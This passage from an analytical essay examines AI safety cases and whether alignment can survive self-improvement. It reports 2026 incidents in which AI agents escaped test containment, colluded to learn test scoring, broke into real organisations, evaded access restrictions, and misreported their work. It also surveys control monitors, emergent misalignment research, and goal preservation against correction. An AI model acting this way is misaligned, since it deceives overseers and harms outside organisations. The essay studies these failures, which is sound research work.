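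The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures. Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models that exploit them. They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a rate at which training stops. Graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since a model that learned to please them might also learn to hide its reasoning. In case alignment fails, the measures also include isolated training environments, records that agents cannot alter, and a monitor that can pause training automatically and alert a staff member.

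According to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also say that staff should write down their dissent in advance, and that the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist should each approve a training run. He wants OpenAI to count an attempted misdeed as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would make the record more informative, because a blocked attempt reveals almost as much about a model's tendencies as a successful one. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement on current practice but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

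Buhl and colleagues' distinction between outcomes and processes helps to explain why. In its August report, Anthropic argues for an outcome, a low risk of catastrophe, and readers can look for weak steps in the argument. OpenAI's guidelines mostly list good practices, and a developer could follow all of them and still need to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. However, it is much easier to check whether a monitor was running during training than to check a judgement such as "somewhat unlikely".

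### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this success is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

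Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design accordingly. AI safety cases usually begin with a finished model, and the developer argues that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because test flights don't crash.

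Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next. Other AI researchers had implied that arguments from a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite may be true, since people have to handle the most powerful and least transparent systems with the greatest care. Without this continuous work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

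Buhl and colleagues' paper came out before this criticism, but it contains part of an answer. They used deployment as their main example, but said that safety cases could also inform training decisions. They noted that some industries write the case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life. They also did not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real model. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis, and OpenAI has since moved its guidelines toward what Feakins and colleagues want.

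Long (2026), another researcher at York, gives a stronger reply in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubting that established methods will transfer to advanced AI even if developers follow them faithfully. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Then they specify the conditions in which it will operate, usually considering only its intended use and not deliberate attacks. Long argues that applying these steps to a very capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. An agent that can write programs and run copies of itself on other computers has no fixed boundary, people use a general-purpose model in almost any conditions, and a scheming model would itself be the attacker.

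Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects weak arguments to pass review under commercial pressure, so that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

Feakins and colleagues are right that work on a safety case should start before a model's release. But nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's aims, the way aircraft designers can calculate how a thicker fan blade will affect the chance of a fracture. Developing the case throughout a model's life should therefore improve the arguments about its inability to cause harm and about safeguards more than the argument that it can be trusted.

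### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

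Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had described how the company assessed severe risks. The process applied to models it had released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. It may therefore not have covered a test on unreleased models.

OpenAI already knew that its tests could miss dangerous behaviour inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions on outside access and published its results, despite instructions to share them only internally. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless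 by itself. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI then restored access. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face breach, it reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks since access was restored. The statement may well have been true, because it concerned one model in everyday internal use and the breach happened in a separate test.

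Safeguards were supposed to keep the agents in the Hugging Face test from doing harm, but the premise that their environment would contain them proved false. A second premise concerned where the danger lay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was responding to the breach and to signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. The agents could also communicate, so it was wrong to assume they would fail separately, and an estimate of what one isolated agent might do would have been a poor guide to what hundreds could do together.

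OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of them when they have tools. It says it should not rely on isolation alone and "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The extra monitoring increases the computing needed for development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

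The new barriers had gaps too. In September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially because risks now appear during development. This supports the objection Feakins and colleagues raised in March.

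### Anthropic's own breaches

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) argued from a comparison with the earlier Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low". According to the card, Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. But Anthropic had qualified the Fable 5 rating. As thezvi quotes it in *Claude Opus 5*, the risk was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

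Six days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests were misconfigured and went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed its assessment of the risk to "low rather than very low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

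The safeguard that failed was again the test environment, which should have kept the models away from real organisations. The argument about trust had a different weakness, because a developer needs a fairly complete record of how its models have behaved to judge the harm from *known* misbehaviour. Some of the breaches had happened months before the July rating but were missing from the public case for it.

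It is less clear what the breaches show about the models' aims. If a model was told to attack a practice target and mistook a real one for it, much of the blame lies with whoever set up the test. If it had reason to think the target was real and carried on, that is much stronger evidence of misalignment. Either way, the breaches do not disprove a rating of "very low", because the rating concerned catastrophic harm and none occurred. Nothing short of a catastrophe would disprove it, which makes such ratings hard to test. Anthropic kept its rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 and again for Mythos 5.2 in November, and thezvi tentatively agreed.

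### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a different sort of test, because the problem was found before release. The model was due out in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, that it was more often deceptive about what it had or had not done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain said it also sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

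The failed premise was that an updated model would be at least as well aligned as the one before. Developers rely on comparisons with earlier models because they save a lot of work. Anthropic used one for Opus 5, though it also looked for new problems in that model. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that looking for new problems is essential, since a later version can lose good behaviour that an earlier one had. Someone or something would have to check a self-improving system for such losses at every step.

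The episode also counts in favour of testing. Deception and overreaching were common enough for internal tests to detect, and OpenAI acted on the results despite the commercial cost. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models by applying further reinforcement learning to the same base model, so it will need to find out whether this behaviour came from the base model or from the training added to it.

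## Could an AI's good motives be as stable as a physical equilibrium?

Developers have to check every new version of an AI for losses of good behaviour like those in GPT-6.1 Astra. Some physical systems stay stable without such checks. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, rolls back if someone nudges it. Richard Loosemore, one of the early AGI designers who expected benign behaviour to follow from good engineering, argued that an AI's motives could have the same kind of stability. If he was right, developers could rely on a general property of the design instead of making a new safety case for each version.

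### Weak constraints

Loosemore's argument depends on a process called weak constraint relaxation. Suppose a smudged letter could be an H or an A. A reader takes it for an H between T and E, but for an A between C and T. The neighbouring letters and the reader's knowledge of English are weak constraints, which means that each favours one reading but can be overruled by enough of the others. Relaxation means that all the parts of a system keep adjusting to one another until they violate as few constraints as possible.

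Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, described human thought as many simple agents that settle in this way. In his account, motives are another, diffuse set of agents that influence the others as they settle. He argued that a system that starts out with broad empathy for people could not adopt a bizarre new motive, because the motive would break too many constraints at once. The system is "always settling back toward a large global attractor", meaning a state that it returns to after a disturbance, like the marble's resting place.

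Loosemore did not think that people are safe. Evolution gave them selfish and aggressive motives as well as kind ones, and he proposed to build an AGI with only the kind ones. Such an AGI would develop only new ideas that fitted its concern for people. If it had the chance to redesign itself, it would want to keep its motives consistent with that concern, so they would not drift. Accidental damage would not make it violent either. A stray cosmic ray that hit its motivation module would be no more likely to do that than to give a person a working third arm. (This has nothing to do with the cosmic-ray argument for colliders.)

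*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) contrasts this design with an AI that stores its goal as an explicit statement and calculates which action best achieves it. Loosemore called it a "single-point-of-failure" because one mistake in that statement can corrupt everything the AI does. Motives spread over thousands of constraints don't depend on any single statement being correct.

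Loosemore (2005) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*. He imagined an AI that begins with only curiosity, reads its own blueprint, and realises that it can choose what to enjoy. Some choices, such as a passion for making paperclips, might lead it to wipe out all sentient beings. Compassion would rule that out, and he expected the AI to be "slightly inclined" to choose it, though he did not consider this a law of nature. As evidence that understanding can override a built-in motive, he mentioned that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress and would gladly switch off his anger permanently.

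But an AI able to reason its way out of a bad motive might also reason its way out of a good one. Loosemore wrote that the AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with", whereas an assurance requires that the starting motives determine the final ones. The 2011 argument is stronger because the AI's thoughts about its own motives would be subject to those motives.

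### A thousand constraints

Loosemore gave no figures, but a toy model shows why the idea is attractive. Take 1,000 units that each have the value +1, for a caring disposition, or −1, for its opposite. Call the value of unit *i* *s<sub>i</sub>*, and measure how well the units agree by adding up the products for all pairs:

*A* = Σ *s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*

The units take turns, each one switching its value if that would increase *A*. The process must stop, since *A* rises with every switch and cannot rise forever. A unit increases *A* by joining the majority. So if all the units start at +1 and a disturbance flips fewer than half of them, every flipped unit returns to +1.

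The disturbance does lasting damage only if it flips more than half. Suppose each unit flips with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. About 100 flips would be typical. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that among *n* independent units the share that flips exceeds its expected value by *t* or more with a probability of at most

e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>

Here *n* is 1,000, the number of components, and *t* is 0.4, the gap between each component's 10% failure rate and 50%. The bound is e<sup>−320</sup>, which is below 10<sup>−138</sup>, and the exact probability is smaller still, so on paper the system practically never fails. By comparison, Kent's strictest limit for a physics experiment was 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

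Independence does nearly all the work in this calculation. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a common-cause failure that flips most of the units together. If *c* is the probability of that event and *q* is the probability that more than half would flip without it, the total risk is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*

The total can never be smaller than *c*, however small *q* becomes. Adding more units makes *q* shrink very fast and leaves the total where it was:

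| Number of units | Chance that more than half flip independently | Total with a 1-in-1,000 common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 10<sup>−13</sup> | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | below 10<sup>−138</sup> | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | below 10<sup>−1389</sup> | about 1 in 1,000 |

A large network has a safety margin against shared disturbances, but a strong enough disturbance would exceed it. If one raised each unit's chance of flipping from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance that more than half of the 1,000 units would flip would still be less than 1 in 10 billion. If it raised each unit's chance to 0.6, a majority would almost certainly flip. And if the 1-in-1,000 event could occur independently each time the AI redesigned itself, the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 redesigns would be 63%.

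The constraints in one AI system would probably all come from the same training data, the same reward signal and the same designers' idea of what caring for people means, so a mistake in any of these could affect them all. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail together, and the parts of a single network are much less separate. Loosemore's constraints are also supposed to reinforce one another. The links that pull one stray unit back to the majority will pull the remaining good units toward the new majority once the majority has changed.

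### Stable around which motives?

If every +1 in the toy model becomes −1, the product for each pair stays the same, and so does *A*, so the pattern in which every unit is uncaring is exactly as stable as the one in which every unit cares. A real AI would have many more possible resting states and no such symmetry, but stability would still preserve whatever motives it settled into, good or bad.

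Anders Sandberg wrote about argument failure with Ord and Hillerbrand in 2008. Three years later, in an exchange with Loosemore, he argued that the designers of a safe AGI must predict that a motive is safe and also implement it properly (Sandberg, 2011, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*).

Prediction is hard because designers must start from an incomplete list of acceptable behaviours and work out a motive that produces all of them without causing misbehaviour in situations nobody has imagined. Implementation is hard because organisations face competitive pressure and programmers make mistakes. Sandberg worried most about an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond. He thought slower progress was much more likely, and expected it to leave time to detect and correct bad motives.

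The stability Loosemore describes would make that correction harder. By his reasoning, an AI whose concern for people was slightly wrong would preserve the error when it redesigned itself.

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, saw some merit in his proposal. As they understand it, a great many concepts would have motivational value, and their "center of gravity" would protect the system when the meaning of one concept changed. People seem to work somewhat like this. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because helping has become valuable to them in its own right.

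The same flexibility lets people acquire new aims, such as stamp collecting. Designers could prevent this by fixing an AI's goals in its code, but the AI's understanding of those goals would still change as it learned. An AI that made people happy in conventional ways might later decide that forcing heroin on them would work better. Herd and colleagues conclude that each remedy for one kind of goal change makes another kind more likely.

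Herd and colleagues also consider an AI that edits its own reward system to get more reward. An AI that judged every change by its current goals would refuse to make that edit, much as Loosemore expected. They find this logic valid in the abstract, but suspect that evaluating every thought that way would be too slow in practice. Whether anyone could prove that goals survive redesign is a separate problem.

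### Would a capable AI correct a misread goal?

Loosemore was also optimistic about an AI that starts with a badly stated goal. In the thought experiment that gave his 2014 paper its title, an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. He thought this scenario was incoherent. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers would be telling it that it had gone wrong here. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. He also argued that an AI that ignored such obvious evidence would have made similar blunders earlier, and so would never have become capable enough to be dangerous.

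Loosemore set out the argument at greater length in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. A commenter there imagined an AI whose programmers had given it a faulty definition of benevolence. Even if the AI realised that they had meant something else, the commenter asked, why would it switch to what they meant if it was programmed to maximise what they wrote? Loosemore answered that this only repeated the position his essay had refuted.

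His answer does not distinguish mistaken beliefs from mistaken goals. An AI that is wrong about which drug cures a disease has a reason to accept correction, because the wrong drug will not achieve its goal. But an AI with the wrong goal may be right about every fact. It can agree that its programmers made a mistake and still have no reason to act on that, unless it already cares what they intended.

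Loosemore did propose to build in such a concern, through code that makes the AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI would not check with them before the rewiring, and said that only an arbitrary decision to rank efficiency above checking produced the disaster. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's story. But Herd and colleagues point out that the AI must also interpret an instruction to check before doing anything people might not like, and its interpretation can change as it learns.

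In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala, who had defended MIRI's position, accepted part of Loosemore's case. He agreed that an AI that misread "make people happy" so badly would also have failed at simple requests, such as stacking blocks or writing a sonnet, long before it became powerful. Sotala defended only the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

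An AI might learn to behave well only while people can punish it, as some humans seem to. It might also lack some unnoticed influence that shapes human values. Sotala describes a socially successful person with little emotional empathy who believed until a rather late age that other people cried deliberately to win sympathy. The person's good behaviour had concealed a completely different understanding of what was going on. Even so, Sotala thought that bright and cautious researchers would probably solve the problem.

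Today's language models support Loosemore on one point, since they learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to behave in particular ways. This is one reason for optimism about alignment. But a model can understand something without acting on it. The models that Owen and Bye tested kept rerunning experiments even after they had identified the gains as luck.

### Narrow training, broad changes

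Loosemore wanted to settle such matters by experiment. "Proofs are for mathematicians," he wrote in a 2005 message quoted in Michael Wilson's *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005). He suggested building small AI systems with different motives, letting them interact in virtual worlds, and looking for signs of breakdown. Wilson granted that the idea did not look unreasonable, but called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He objected both to the experiments and to generalising from them.

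Researchers have since done something comparable with language models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, about power, harm and social views, an effect called emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a forbidden request, because the altered model may still refuse such requests.

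Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. A single rank-1 adapter, a tiny add-on that shifts a layer's output along one direction, can cause it.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that such rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

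*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence of a common cause inside the model. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout the fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned, and more so the more strongly they were added. The researchers acknowledge that a general improvement in alignment could also explain the removal result. Still, the two results together make a common cause the more natural explanation, and adding more constraints would not fix that kind of weakness.

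Fine-tuning also seems to produce this broad change readily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for versions of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The broad change is not inevitable, since other researchers have avoided it by adding a penalty during training, but someone has to know that the penalty is needed.

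It is less clear how easily the change can be reversed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces most of one apparent recovery to a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. The models had seemed to recover almost at once, after only a few good examples, like a marble rolling back into its bowl. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour repeatedly. They also found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data, and saw only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. This is in some tension with the persona result, and the cause remains contested.

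Another way of restoring good behaviour only partly worked. The researchers who had fine-tuned Llama on financial data pushed its activations in a direction associated with honesty, taken from the original model. The fine-tuned model then scored higher than the original on an honesty test, but more than 20% of its answers to the other questions were still misaligned.

These experiments partly support Loosemore's picture, because training a model on one disposition changes many others. But he expected this connection to protect good motives, and in these experiments it spreads bad ones. Modest training can also move models back and forth, so they lack the stability of a marble in a deep bowl.

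Loosemore could object that nobody designed these models' motives the way he proposed. They learned from human writing, which is full of the selfishness and aggression he wanted to leave out. He wrote that his kind of system has more in common with neural networks than with logic-based AI, but he also wrote that nobody had yet built a complete one. The experiments therefore do not test his design directly. Fine-tuning is also a deliberate outside push, not random damage or a change the AI chose for itself, and a strong enough push will upset any equilibrium. But the pushes in these experiments were small, and a self-improving AI would retrain itself or its successors on narrow tasks all the time.

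## Can alignment be guaranteed to survive self-improvement?

Loosemore expected weak constraints to keep an AI's good motives in place as it redesigned itself, but nobody has yet built the kind of system he had in mind. Researchers have sought firmer assurance in mathematical proof, by having a system change itself only after proving that the change is acceptable. Others hope to use a chain of checks, in which people and the current AI examine each new AI before anyone relies on it.

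### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design that relies on proof. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, whatever the designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine is doing.

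The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The proof doesn't have to establish how much better the new code is. For example, to justify a subroutine that runs twice as fast, the machine only has to show that the time saved over its lifetime will exceed the installation time.

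Schmidhuber proved that such a machine would not adopt the first small improvement and miss a better one. A proof that switching now is better than carrying on unchanged already takes into account every rewrite the search might find later, because carrying on includes continuing the search.

This theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because a machine could prove anything from contradictory axioms, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. The theorem also holds for any formally stated utility function, so a machine that valued only paperclips would improve itself just as reliably as one that valued people. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the machine's reward inputs. Seizing control of those inputs could count as a provable improvement unless the axioms excluded it.

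A Gödel machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. This did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought people could hardly do better when no proof exists. But AI developers improve their models all the time without proofs, by trying changes and testing the results. A developer who insisted on proof would probably fall behind one who did not.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) still classed the Gödel machine as a theoretical vision. Its practical descendants use tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually build on whichever version scores best on a programming benchmark, but Wang and colleagues found that this score did not match a version's potential for further self-improvement. If testing one version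 reveals little about how capable its descendants will be, a good alignment score is probably also weak evidence that they will be aligned.

### Would an AI protect its own goals?

Proof might be unnecessary if capable systems kept their goals anyway. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all of them would try to. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can predict that there would be fewer paperclips if someone changed its goal to collecting stamps. That result is bad by its present goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. It has the same reason to reject any redesign of itself that would replace the goal.

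He also expected such systems to clarify their goals. In a talk on the same argument, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a chess-playing system that people also want to play checkers. The system has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function can express the answer. But making a vague goal exact could change it in practice, because the exact version may differ from what people meant.

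Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. An AI could give itself a real desire for revenge to deter rivals who can read its code.

Omohundro's argument is about what an AI would try to do, and an AI that sincerely tries to build a faithful successor can still make a mistake. An AI with a harmful goal would also protect that goal. The argument assumes a fairly definite goal, which present language models may not have, since their dispositions shift after modest fine-tuning. Omohundro concluded that designers would have to take great care to prevent harm, even from systems with harmless goals.

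### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI, A, reasons from a set of axioms, T. It plans to build a more capable successor, B, which will use the same axioms and will act only after proving in T that the action is safe. A cannot predict each of B's actions, since that would require A to be as capable as B. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning.

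A therefore has to reason about B in general terms:

1. B will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever B does will be safe.

The problem is in the second step, which requires A to prove within T, for every possible action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if T can already prove that the action is safe.

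To prove this, let φ be the statement "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. If T proved ψ, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. Combining this with the meaning of ψ, it would then prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
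3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining this to step 2, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. The sentence in step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check that proof, so T proves "T proves ψ".
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves φ.

This argument holds whatever the button does. If T included the trust principle for every statement, it would prove that every action is safe, and also that 0 = 1. A system that trusts every proof from its own axioms in this way is inconsistent, so its safety proofs are worthless.

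*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorem to AI models that gain stronger reasoning abilities over time, and concludes that they cannot achieve unrestricted self-verification at any stage. The obstacle also affects Gödel machines, which can still adopt a faster subroutine that gives the same results but cannot justify a new proof searcher just by arguing that everything the searcher proves will be true.

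Löb's theorem shows only that A cannot establish B's safety by this route; B may still be safe. If an engineer outside the system has other reasons to believe the axioms, the engineer can consistently trust whatever B proves from them. The obstacle is therefore most serious for an AI that approves its successors without an outside check.

### Partial ways round it

MIRI's researchers studied this problem because they expected that the first self-improving AI would need to reason about much more capable versions of itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes such reasoning, done reliably, as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests.

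One approach gives A stronger axioms than B. If A has all of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can trust B, which has only T, without contradiction. But B cannot trust a successor that also uses T. Designers could start with ten layers of extra axioms and let each generation pass on one fewer, but the chain would stop when the layers ran out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that avoid this decline. A tiling agent approves successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical devices that let the pattern continue, but considered the puzzle only partly solved. Their main results concerned agents that reason with certainty, and they left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities.

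Designers can also keep part of the system fixed, such as a small checker that the AI may not rewrite and that accepts only changes that come with a valid proof. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that requiring a proof with each modification makes it possible to prove properties even of programs that inspect and change themselves. The drawback is that the AI can never improve the checker or its axioms. The checker must also be impossible to bypass, and in the Hugging Face breach an assumption about containment failed.

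Another line of work replaces certainty with probability. Alfred Tarski proved that no language that can express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that a system can nevertheless assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If it assigns a sentence a probability strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, it can assign probability 1 to the statement that its probability for that sentence lies between *a* and *b*.

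Their solution avoids paradox by letting the system know its own probabilities only imprecisely. An example is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than 1". If the system gave it a probability below 1, it would be certain of that fact, and therefore certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction. So it must give the sentence a probability of exactly 1. Yet it can't know this exactly, because it is certain that the probability is above 0.999, and above any other number less than 1, but also certain that it is below 1.

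*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) explains why such a system might escape Gödel's limits. Giving a statement probability 1 does not imply that it is true, so a system may be able, without contradiction, to give probability 1 to everything it proves. But for the same reason, an AI's complete confidence in its successor would not guarantee that the successor was safe. Christiano and his colleagues proved only that suitable probabilities exist, and no program can compute them.

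*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by MIRI researchers, presents logical induction, a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and keeps revising those probabilities. It sets them so that, if they were prices in a betting market, no efficient betting strategy with limited losses could win an unlimited amount. In the long run, a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities, much as a person trusts what they will believe after more thought.

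The theorems guarantee accurate beliefs only "in the long run", which is a weakness in a safety argument. They give no useful date by which a particular belief will be accurate, so they do not help if the AI's first major rewrite comes before that belief is accurate. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to prove an AI safe. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs compute and that some programs have and others don't. It states that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

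A perfect safety checker is impossible because it could solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always answer this question. Given any program H, we can write a new program that runs H and then, if H finishes, does something harmful. The new program is unsafe exactly when H finishes, so correctly determining whether it is safe would also determine whether H finishes.

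The theorem concerns a checker that must be right about *every* program. It does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe, or from writing a program so that the proof is easy. Programmers have proved important properties of compilers and operating-system kernels. A checker can also return "don't know", and the developer can then reject the change. This would rule out some safe improvements, but would not let an unsafe one through.

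Schmidhuber also pointed out that Rice's theorem covers programs with unlimited running time, while a real machine goes through a limited number of events in its lifetime. In principle, someone could check them all, but in practice there are far too many, since even 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10<sup>301</sup> different states.

Löb's theorem raises a separate difficulty. In the discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested requiring a proof of safety for each modification, even if that meant rejecting safe changes that nobody could prove safe. Another replied that MIRI's research had started from this idea, and that the Löbian obstacle would arise even if every safe change had a proof. The system would still have to justify trusting a successor's future proofs.

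### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a three-part approach to using proofs with powerful AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

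*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an AI sets two switches at a railway junction with two trains. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn. The world model would describe the track and the trains, and the specification would forbid any setting in which both trains turn. The verifier would then check a proof that the AI never chooses that setting.

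This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI with unknown motives could produce a proof thousands of pages long, and a small, well-tested program could check each step.

But the proof covers only the model. If ice jams a switch, or someone at the next station overrides the controls, the trains may crash even though the theorem is correct. The risk of argument failure that Ord and colleagues described therefore remains. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model omits something important, and a 1-in-100 chance that the omission leads to disaster, the risk is still 1 in 100,000, however carefully the verifier checks the proof.

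Supporters of the approach can answer that a model may include uncertainty, and that the system can switch to a simple backup when events depart from the model. That should work well for railways, power grids and other systems that engineers understand. Giddings and Mangano could rely on tested laws of gravity to work out what a black hole would do inside a star. An AGI that dealt with people, companies and other AIs would need a model of all of them, and nobody has one as reliable as the laws of gravity.

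### When a small error in the goal matters more

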